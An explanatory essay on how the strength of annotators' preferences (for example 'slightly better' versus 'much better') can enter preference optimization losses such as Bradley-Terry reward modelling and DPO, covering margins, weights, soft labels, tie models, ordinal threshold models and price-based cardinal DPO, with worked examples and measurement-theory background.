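# How the strength of a preference should enter preference optimization objectives

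## Training on preferences and the places where strength can enter

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and a pair of responses to it, then marks the one they prefer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the other. Developers apply it late, to a model that can already follow instructions, partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Many annotators also record how much better the preferred response is. This grade ("slightly", "better", "much better") is a strength label, and the standard training objectives ignore it. Researchers have proposed several ways to use it, most of which add a single symbol to one short formula. On the same data, these proposals can differ even in which response they train a model to favour.

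### From choices to rewards

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta gathered preference pairs for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from different variants of the model, and chose one under written criteria for helpfulness or safety. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, so that new pairs reflected the newest version of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers instead held whole conversations and picked one of two candidate replies at each turn. When the task was to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply.

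The older way of using such choices has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to give higher scores to preferred responses. The reward model is a language model whose output layer returns a single number, the score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model that generates responses so that its responses score highly.

The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and d for the reward gap, r(x, A) − r(x, B). Then

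P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(d),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Read backwards, the gap is the log-odds of the choice, d = ln[P/(1 − P)]. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, since only the difference enters.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry model to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. An alternative that goes back to Thurstone uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and usually gives a very similar fit. Statisticians often use "strength" for the worth of a single item, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) does, whereas a strength label describes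 a comparison between two items. The logarithm of an item's worth corresponds to its reward.

Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood gives the loss on one pair:

L = −log σ(d), with d = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected).

The loss is large when the reward model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks toward zero as the gap in favor of the preferred response grows. Anthropic's researchers checked whether the fitted gaps behave like log-odds on held-out data. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the share of pairs ranked correctly closely followed σ(d). Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

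### From reward maximization to direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the quantity that the reinforcement learning stage maximizes for each prompt:

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the language model in training and π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the same model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could drift toward text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

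The derivation takes four steps.

1. Divide by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.
2. Define a new distribution, π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best possible model is π\* itself.
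3. Solve that definition for the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible text.
4. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels.

What remains is a reward gap that needs only the probabilities of two models. With π in place of the unknown optimum,

d = β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)].

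Each of the two terms is an implicit reward. The DPO loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, so almost any proposal for using strength in one also applies to the other.

How hard a pair pushes on the model depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −σ(−d), so the gradient on the pair is proportional to σ(−d). In terms of the model's parameters θ, it is

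−β σ(−d) · [∇θ log π(preferred|x) − ∇θ log π(rejected|x)].

A gradient step on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−d) scales the step, where d is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a gap of 2, and 0.12 for a pair that it ranks correctly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor, the method could make the language model degenerate.

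At the start of DPO the trained model and the reference model are the same, so every log ratio is zero, d is zero, and σ(−d) is one half. Every pair therefore begins with the same pull on its reward gap, whether the annotator found the preferred response barely better or far better. The resulting change in the parameters still varies from pair to pair, because the bracketed term depends on the texts. Measured on the log-probabilities, the starting pull is β/2. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested that prediction by training a four-billion-parameter model at several values of β. The average gradient at the first logged step, divided by β, stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. The pulls diverge later in training, but they depend on the model's errors, not on the strength label.

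### Two labelling scales

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose one response and then rate how much better it was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest rating covers both annotators who thought the responses were nearly equal and those who couldn't tell which was better.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used six signed levels for Nvidia's public HelpSteer2 dataset. A score of −3 means that response 1 is much better, −2 that it is better and −1 that it is slightly better; 1, 2 and 3 mean the same for response 2. The scale has no zero, because the researchers wanted to discourage sitting on the fence, though annotators could reject a pair in which neither response was valid. Written guidelines give each level a fairly concrete meaning:

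- "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste. The two responses should not differ in correctness or in how well they follow the instructions, and an annotator who sees a tie should prefer the shorter one.
- "Better" is for a clear advantage where, for example, the worse response is still appropriate, or both are correct and one is clearer.
- "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other is not, when only one follows the instructions, or when readability differs greatly.

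Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three scores were still too far apart or averaged out to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied the graded scale to a later dataset, again with three to five annotators per sample.

Developers have often discarded most of the information in these labels. Anthropic's 2022 interface recorded preference strength, but the researchers used it only to drop comparisons at the weakest level and treated the rest as binary labels of equal weight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used only pairs from the top two levels for both reward modeling and DPO. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers generally reduce ratings to a chosen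 and a rejected response, which makes the data easy to optimize on but loses the size of the difference.

### What a strong answer may mean

An annotator who ticks "much better" may be reporting a large difference in quality, which is mostly what the HelpSteer2 guidelines call for. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) similarly defines preference strength as the difference in utility between two options, and explains why a ranking alone can be insufficient. Suppose an AI system must choose between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and a safe action with mediocre results. The choice depends on how much people prefer good outcomes to mediocre ones, which a ranking doesn't show.

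The same tick may instead mean that the annotator is highly confident. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labelers used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Confidence can easily fail to match the size of the difference. If two responses are identical except for a typo, an annotator can be certain which is better and still think the difference tiny. If two long legal analyses reach opposite conclusions, the same annotator may know that one is badly wrong and have no idea which.

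An annotator may also express a strong preference because the stakes are high. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives the example of an annotator strongly preferring the other response when one contains harmful or toxic content. One limerick can be far funnier than another with no practical consequences, whereas a small omission in medical advice may matter a great deal. Meta recorded something close to stakes separately by asking its safety annotators which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, only the preferred response was safe.

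The Bradley-Terry model does not make these distinctions. In it, a large gap and a near-certain choice are the same thing. If two responses differ only by a typo and almost everyone picks the one without it, the fitted gap is large, however trivial the typo. The model also leaves out stakes. Stakes affect how much an error on a pair matters, which is a reason to fit that pair more carefully but does not by itself imply a larger gap. Any objective that uses strength labels depends on an interpretation of what they mean, even if its designers never state one.

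### Five places in the objective

Preference strength can enter the loss on a pair at five points. In each formula, d is the reward gap between the two responses, computed from a reward model or from DPO's implicit rewards.

| Place | Loss on one pair | What the strength label does |
|---|---|---|
| Category | −log[σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)] | It is itself the outcome to predict; t₁ and t₂ are the category thresholds on either side of the answer |
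| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | It sets m, the amount by which the gap must exceed zero before the loss becomes small |
| Weight | −w · log σ(d) | It sets w, which multiplies the whole loss of the pair |
| Target | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | It sets p, a soft label between 0 and 1 that replaces the all-or-nothing choice |
| Noise scale | −log σ(d/s) | It informs s, the amount of random variation in the judgment |

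Llama 2's reward models used a margin that was larger for pairs with more distinct responses. Amini and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO and called the margin an offset. Wang and colleagues compared a margin of 1, 2 or 3 with a weight of 1, 2 or 3 on the same data. Margins and weights act differently from the first step. At d = 0, a margin of 3 raises the pull from 0.5 to 0.95, while a weight of 3 raises it to 1.5. Kruzhilov's table of DPO variants includes one with a soft label, but it uses the same fixed value for all pairs, so strength plays no role.

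Plain choices are not enough to identify the noise scale. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus random noise of size s, where s depends on the prompt. The probability of preferring A is then σ(d/s), where d is the reward gap. Doubling both d and s leaves this probability unchanged, so choices identify only the ratio. A 73% preference may come from a gap of 1 with s = 1 or a gap of 3 with s = 3. Khorasani and colleagues also distinguish the margin from the category an annotator chooses. A loss with a margin does not give the probability that an annotator will answer "much better", because modeling that answer also requires the boundaries between categories.

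### Ten votes on one pair

Suppose ten people judge the same pair of responses. Six say A is slightly better, and four say B is much better. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, this split could easily arise if A were tidier but contained a factual error that only four people noticed. It could also reflect a difference in taste, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

Ignoring strength, and counting d in favour of A, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

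−0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d).

The slope of the average loss is σ(d) − 0.6, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.6. The best-fitting gap, the value of d that minimizes the average loss when d can take any value, is therefore ln(6/4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. In DPO with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, this gap makes A about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference model.

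Real datasets seldom have ten votes per comparison. OpenAI's summarization project usually collected one label per comparison, and HelpSteer2 reduces its three to five scores to one. With a single vote for A, the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap fits best. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and because the same parameters must also fit the other pairs. With the ten votes here, the best gap is finite. More of them favour A, but their average score on HelpSteer2's numbering favours B by 0.6. The comparison of the five losses uses these same ten votes, and a positive d always favours A.

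## What strength labels add to plain choices

Strength labels take annotators extra time and arguably add nothing to plain choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people prefer A to B determines the reward gap between them. A 95% win rate implies a gap of about 2.9, almost three times the gap of 1 implied by a 73% win rate. On this view, an annotator who adds "much better" to a choice is guessing at a number that could be estimated more reliably from repeated choices.

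### Measuring differences by counting choices

The idea is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he started from the observation that the same specimen strikes a judge as better on some occasions than on others. Let u₁ and u₂ be the typical impressions that two specimens make, and s₁ and s₂ the spreads of those impressions. Then

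u₁ − u₂ = z · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The value z comes from the normal curve and depends only on the share of judgments that favour specimen 1: it is 0 for 50%, about 0.55 for 71% and 1.64 for 95%. If ρ is zero and all specimens have the same spread, the difference is 1.41 · z spreads, which is the normal-curve counterpart of computing d from the log-odds.

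The economist Gerard Debreu asked a more general question in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958): when do choice probabilities fix a scale of differences at all? Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives two conditions under which some utility function u satisfies

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Debreu's result derives a scale from choice probabilities under two conditions. Under the first, the quadruple condition, a beats b at least as often as c beats d if and only if a beats c at least as often as b beats d. The second requires a rich supply of options, so that if a beats b with a probability above some value and beats c with a probability below it, there is an option that a beats with exactly that probability. Davidson and Marschak (1958, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*) add that only the zero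 and the unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary. Such a scale is cardinal, meaning that it makes sense to call one difference twice another, whereas an ordinal scale only ranks options. Debreu's result does not depend on the logistic curve.

### Too few judgments of too many pairs

Choices can in principle carry cardinal information, but the first practical problem is the number of judgments needed. Thurstone's law assumes an observer who compares each pair often enough to produce a meaningful proportion. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)) for n judgments and a true share p. For the ten votes on A and B, the best-fitting gap is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.65, so even its sign is uncertain. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 judgments of the same pair, and estimating a gap of 2.9 that precisely takes about 530.

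Psychologists and statisticians have had data in which many people compare the same pair of options. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyzes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, with 26 students undecided, and most of the other fourteen pairs also drew about 300 answers. Preference datasets for language models contain a great many pairs of responses, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that each pair is typically compared only once.

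A reward model partly makes up for this by pooling across pairs. If annotators reject the response with a wrong date in 95% of the pairs that contain one, the model can learn a gap near 2.9 for such pairs even though nobody judged any of them twice. Anthropic's researchers found calibration in their helpfulness models, which suggests that pooling can work well. But the same pooled frequency can have different causes. Every annotator might favour the correct date 95% of the time, or annotators might agree on every pair but favour the wrong date on one pair in twenty, for reasons the model can't detect. In the second case, the gap of 2.9 reflects information the model lacks, not hesitation among annotators.

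Pooling votes across people raises a similar problem. Thurstone extended his law to groups in which each person judges a pair once, and thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements." The ten votes could easily come from a group like that. Their 6–4 split yields the same gap whether B's four supporters care a little or a lot.

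Finally, choice frequencies can be converted into differences in quality only if judgments are equally noisy everywhere. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone described three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Judges' impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. If B is one unit better than A and C is 1.5 units better than B, judges will prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the differences are unequal. Thurstone found constant noise plausible for lifted weights but doubted it for English composition, and noise is surely no more uniform across chatbot prompts, which range from arithmetic to poetry.

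### A theorem about trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum have a more basic objection to plain choices. Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, and a gain on one prompt may come with a loss on another. To choose well between two models, a developer has to know which change matters more. Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm can choose reliably if its data record only which response in each pair is better. However many pairs the data contain, the algorithm will fail to return the most preferred model for some set of feasible models and some preference.

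The proof needs only two models and two prompts.

1. Suppose that the models differ only in how they answer a medical question and a request for a limerick. Model 1 gives the better medical answer, and Model 2 writes the better limerick.
2. Two people agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One values the medical improvement at 5 and the better limerick at 1, so she prefers Model 1. The other has these values reversed and prefers Model 2.
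3. Since they agree on every pair, they produce identical datasets of choices.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model for both people, and for one of them it is the wrong model.

(The prompts and numbers are illustrative. The proof itself requires only that the two people rank the responses alike and the models differently.)

The theorem is correct, but it is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often an algorithm that ignores strength would choose badly in practice. It also assumes a forced trade-off, meaning that no feasible model gives the better answer to both prompts. If one did, both people would prefer it, and plain choices would be enough to find it. To show that trade-offs do occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. This evidence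 is suggestive at most, because the loss on a held-out pair can also rise when its label conflicts with those of similar training pairs or when the model generalizes poorly.

The same construction also shows a limit of coarse strength labels. Two people might both call the medical answer and the limerick "much better" but disagree about which improvement is larger. A few grades of strength rule out many such disagreements, but not all. Whitfill and Slocum therefore want a scale on which 5 counts for five times as much as 1. They argue that an ordinary rating scale does not provide this.

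### Whether random choice rescues plain data

The theorem's proof assumes that each person gives a fixed verdict on each pair, whereas Bradley-Terry assumes that choices are random. If Bradley-Terry is right, the person with values 5 and 1 will choose the better medical answer 99% of the time and the better limerick 73% of the time, and the other person's rates will be swapped. With enough repeated judgments, their datasets will differ, so step 3 of the proof will fail.

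Inferring strength from choice frequencies assumes that people waver less the more a difference matters to them, which is often false. Davidson and Marschak noticed the problem in 1958: people always choose six cents over five, and they always choose a fortune over nothing. Taken literally, the equal frequencies imply that the two differences in utility are equal, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". They suggested restricting the theory to choices that people sometimes make the other way, but did not work out the axioms this would require. Bradley-Terry doesn't solve the problem, since an option that always wins gets an infinite estimate, as Cattelan notes. For language models, large, obvious improvements produce near-unanimous choices, so frequencies provide the least information about strength for the pairs where a developer most needs to tell a serious error from a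 typo.

Choice frequencies can misrepresent the strength of a preference even when the choices aren't unanimous. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, discuss an example that the statistician Leonard Savage put to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly to the pony, and between the pony and a fancier bicycle, leaning slightly to the bicycle. If he follows each leaning 55% of the time, each gap is 0.2 in log-odds. The gaps add up to 0.4, so he should choose the fancier bicycle over the ordinary one about 60% of the time, but he chooses it every time, without hesitation. The same can easily happen with pairs of responses. Two essays that take different approaches may be hard to compare, while a lightly corrected copy of one plainly beats the original.

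Baccelli and Mongin conclude more generally that the axioms behind random-choice models do not mention strength of preference, so they do not justify reading the resulting numbers as strengths. These models were meant for people who have no stable ranking, or who have one but make mistakes in acting on it, and there is little reason to expect the rate of mistakes to measure how much a person cares.

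Training requires two further assumptions. The first is that averages on the reward scale are meaningful, because developers maximize average reward. Ryan shows that this requires a condition beyond Debreu's: if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, the same must hold after each option is replaced by a gamble between itself and one fixed alternative, at the same odds. The second assumption is that noise is equal across prompts. Debreu's conditions are hard to apply across prompts because the quadruple condition involves choosing between a and c, and annotators are never asked to compare answers to different prompts, such as an answer about medication and a limerick. The common scale across prompts therefore rests entirely on the assumption of equal noise.

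Choices can still be evidence of strength. Suppes and Winet proposed a different kind of choice in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955). A housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and the trade she picks shows which improvement she values more. The equivalent for a language model would be to ask which of two prompts should get its better answer. This choice supplies the comparison that the theorem shows to be missing, without requiring a numerical rating.

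### Asking annotators for a price

Willingness to pay is another way to compare improvements. If someone would pay $5 to replace one answer and $1 to replace another, the first replacement is worth more to them. Baccelli and Mongin accept this as a way to derive preference differences, provided that some sum of money always exactly offsets a difference and that the ranking of sums doesn't depend on the item at stake. Whitfill and Slocum make the stronger assumption that every dollar is worth the same to a person, so a $5 price means five times the improvement of a $1 price. Given prices for all pairs, they prove that fitting rewards to the prices by squared error and then maximizing average reward yields the most preferred feasible model. Their version for direct training, cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the DPO loss with (d − w)², where w is the price.

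Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They chose the better response in each pair, then stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. For part of the data, labelers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement set to 1. They reported that adding a price took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. On the normalized scale, an ordinary answer about data structures was valued at 6.34 over a spreadsheet error message, while a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13 over the alternative.

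Whitfill and Slocum report that CDPO predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than DPO, and they take this as evidence that the prices contain information that Bradley-Terry misses. But the comparison favours CDPO, because CDPO is trained on squared error against prices and DPO is not. They also observe that the prices do not follow a logistic distribution. However, Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated judgments of one pair, not for the gaps across different pairs.

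Their training experiments test more directly whether strength helps. In one, labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then used DPO or CDPO to choose a mixture of the two. Over 401 cases, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This is the closest thing to a test of the theorem, and it suggests that the problem is real but moderate, because plain choices already led to the right model in five cases out of six. CDPO's advantage may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, and because labelers who had just priced three improvements could add up those prices before choosing a model.

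Another experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of responses, CDPO trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the exact score differences, and DPO trained the same model on only their signs. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the higher-scoring response was always labeled as preferred, no matter how small the difference, which removed the randomness from which Bradley-Terry is supposed to recover strength. Drawing each label at random with probability σ(d) would have tested the redundancy argument.

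The last experiment trained the same model on the human prices. Its results, all for β = 0.1, were mixed:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
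| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better than DPO where the stakes are higher and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both methods rank held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error margins for these figures. The results also vary widely with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranks 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both rank only 34% correctly. The two methods score nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

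In all three experiments, CDPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the strength labels. A run with the squared loss and the same target for every pair would have separated the two effects.

### Comparing one person's strength with another's

The five labelers' prices went into one dataset. An old objection to combining them is that perhaps nobody can say whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. Baccelli and Mongin note that "ordinalism" in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, often means denying that such comparisons are possible. Prices don't solve this problem, because a rich person may offer more for an improvement than a poorer person who values it more.

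Whitfill and Slocum say they have no aggregation problem because they want to learn a single preference, the developer's. But they divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a proof that multiplying all rewards by one positive constant leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The proof concerns only one person's rewards. Each training pair had only one labeler, so dividing by a different constant for each labeler changes how much the prompts count relative to one another. Suppose one labeler offers $10 and $2 for two improvements, and another offers $1 and 20 cents for two others. Their answers become identical after the division. That is right if the first labeler just tends to name higher hypothetical prices, but not if she happened to see prompts on which more was at stake.

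Social choice theory offers an argument for adding preference strengths across people. In 1953, John Harsanyi argued that choosing a social arrangement is like choosing under uncertainty, without knowing which place in society one will occupy. As *Expected utility* (2002) recounts, he concluded that people who maximize expected utility would choose utilitarian arrangements, those with the greatest total utility. John Rawls assumed far more cautious choosers and argued for putting the worst-off first. Harsanyi's argument supports adding strengths that are already on a common scale. Neither argument supplies that scale, though identifying the worst-off also requires one.

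Measurement theory shows that reward gaps can be compared between people if their scales have the same unit, even if the zero points differ. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices although one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Pairwise data therefore can't be used to tell who is better off overall, but comparing reward gaps doesn't require knowing that.

Even the unit of strength can be approximate. If "slightly better" counts for 1 and "much better" for 3, the ten votes give A a total of 6 and B a total of 12. B stays ahead as long as this scoring overstates the strength of its supporters' preferences, relative to those of A's supporters, by less than a factor of two. Dropping the strength labels still involves a comparison of strength, because counting each vote once treats all ten preferences as equally strong, which the annotators in this example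 said they were not.

Developers can also define the unit of strength. HelpSteer2's guidelines do this for each grade, and a shared reference improvement does something similar for prices. Annotators then apply the developer's standard, so an annotator who uses the top grade too freely makes a calibration error that training or statistical adjustment might correct. This works well for factual accuracy but is much less convincing for humour or politics, where a developer may be asking people because it has no standard of its own.

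## Modelling strength as a graded answer

"Slightly better" is one of a few ordered answers, whereas a price is a number. The tally that gave A 6 points and B 12 assumed that one "much better" equals three "slightly betters", but the answers themselves don't determine that rate. Psychologists and statisticians can avoid choosing it by hand. They model how likely each answer is at each reward gap, then find the gap that makes the observed answers most likely. The model predicts the strength label, just as Bradley-Terry predicts the plain choice.

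### Ties as a middle answer

The simplest graded scale adds "no preference" to the two choices. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to register a small difference. Suppose a judge perceives the reward gap d plus random logistic noise, and declares a tie whenever the perceived gap lies within a distance a of zero. Then

P(A wins) = σ(d − a), P(B wins) = σ(−d − a),

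and the remaining probability goes to ties. The number a is a category threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set it to ln 3, about 1.10, which makes two equally good responses tie half the time.

Davidson proposed a different model in 1970 to keep Luce's rule that A wins e^d times as often as B, whether or not judges may declare ties. Rao and Kupper's model breaks that rule. With a = 1.10 and d = 1, A wins 4.4 times as often as B, rather than 2.7 times. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so the three outcomes have relative weights e^(d/2) for A, e^(−d/2) for B and a constant for a tie. The model becomes Bradley-Terry as the constant shrinks to zero, and the probability of a tie approaches 1 as the constant grows without limit (Mattos and Ramos,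 2021, *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*).

Unlike DPO, both models give training a reason to keep a gap small. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the gradient of a tied pair's log-likelihood with respect to d is σ(a − d) − σ(a + d). This is zero at d = 0, negative when d is positive and positive when d is negative, so a tie moves the gap towards zero from either side. Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization, using ties that were selected automatically rather than labelled by people. For translation they paired the two outputs whose automatic quality scores were closest, and for summarization they took the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap under a model already trained with DPO. Adding these pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse, since it has to treat each one as a clear win, but did not harm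 the versions with a tie model. The added pairs kept the trained model closer to the reference model both with ordinary DPO and with the tie models.

### A noisy gap between thresholds

The cumulative model extends Rao and Kupper's idea to any number of answers. As Cattelan recounts, Alan Agresti adapted it to graded comparisons in 1992. The annotator again perceives d plus logistic noise, but now several thresholds divide the scale into intervals, and the annotator gives the answer whose interval contains the perceived gap. For an answer between thresholds t₁ and t₂,

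P(answer) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d),

and the loss is −log P(answer). The lowest answer has t₁ = −∞ and the highest has t₂ = +∞. If swapping the two responses simply reverses the answer, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. With normal noise in place of logistic, the model extends Thurstone's. Cattelan fits that version to the survey of Vienna students and finds that they reported no preference when the perceived difference was below 0.153, on a scale where London beats Paris by 0.43.

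Test theory has used the same formula since 1969, when the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published her graded-response model for exam questions marked in several grades. The probability of reaching at least grade k is σ(a(θ − b_k)), where θ is the student's ability, b_k is the question's threshold for that grade, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. For preferences, the reward gap replaces ability and each annotator replaces a question. A strict annotator has thresholds far from zero. The parameter a is the inverse of the noise scale, so it is low for an erratic annotator. A single set of thresholds leaves out differences in strictness between annotators. Cattelan describes models in which thresholds differ between people, partly because some people use only some of the categories.

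The effect on training follows from the slope of log P(answer) with respect to d, which simplifies to

pull on d = σ(t₁ − d) − σ(d − t₂).

The lower threshold pulls the gap up and the upper threshold pulls it down. The table shows the pull for three answers in favour of A, with thresholds at 0, 1 and 2, alongside the pull of a plain choice of A under Bradley-Terry.

| Answer | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
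|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen, strength ignored | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| A slightly better | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.83 |
| A better | 0.61 | 0.23 | −0.61 |
| A much better | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A gap of 3 is too large for "slightly better", and the model pushes it back down harder than DPO pushes any pair at the start of training. Only the top answer, "much better", has no upper threshold, so it always pushes the gap up. The upper thresholds matter most when each pair has one label. A single plain vote for A has no finite best-fitting gap, but a single "slightly better" fits best at 0.5 and a single "better" at 1.5, the midpoints of their intervals.

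For fixed thresholds, the loss also splits into two familiar parts:

−log P(answer) = −log σ(d − t₁) − log σ(t₂ − d) + constant.

The first part is a margin loss with margin t₁. A margin objective keeps that part and drops the second. The constant depends only on the distance between the two thresholds.

### Odds between neighbouring answers

Agresti's other proposal, the adjacent-categories model, does without a perceived gap. It describes the odds between each answer and the next one up the scale:

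log[P(next answer up) / P(this answer)] = c + d,

where c may differ from step to step but the effect of d may not. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) gives the general form for medical outcomes, and notes that if the effect may also differ between steps, the model becomes ordinary multinomial regression, which ignores the order of the answers. With two answers the adjacent-categories model is Bradley-Terry, and with three it is Davidson's model. Agresti found it easier to interpret than the cumulative model, because each of its odds compares two specific answers, not two groups of answers.

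Numbering the answers makes its main property visible. Give the six answers of a HelpSteer2-style scale equally spaced scores r, from −2.5 for "B much better" to 2.5 for "A much better". The model is then

P(r) = f(r) · e^(r·d) / (sum of f(r′) · e^(r′·d) over all answers r′),

where f is the distribution of answers for two equally good responses. The loss is

−log P(r) = log(sum of f(r′) · e^(r′·d)) − r·d − log f(r).

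The first term does not depend on the annotator's answer, and the last does not depend on d. The answer therefore affects training only through −r·d, which is linear in the signed score r. The pull on d is r minus the average score the model predicts at the current gap. If f is symmetric, the predicted average is zero at d = 0, so the pulls there are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the three answers in favour of A. "Slightly better" pulls d down once the predicted average passes 0.5, while the top answer always pulls d up because the average cannot reach 2.5.

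The linearity depends on equal spacing, which is an assumption about how annotators use the scale. HelpSteer2 numbers its answers −3 to 3 without a zero, so using those numbers directly would make the step from "B slightly better" to "A slightly better" twice as large as any other.

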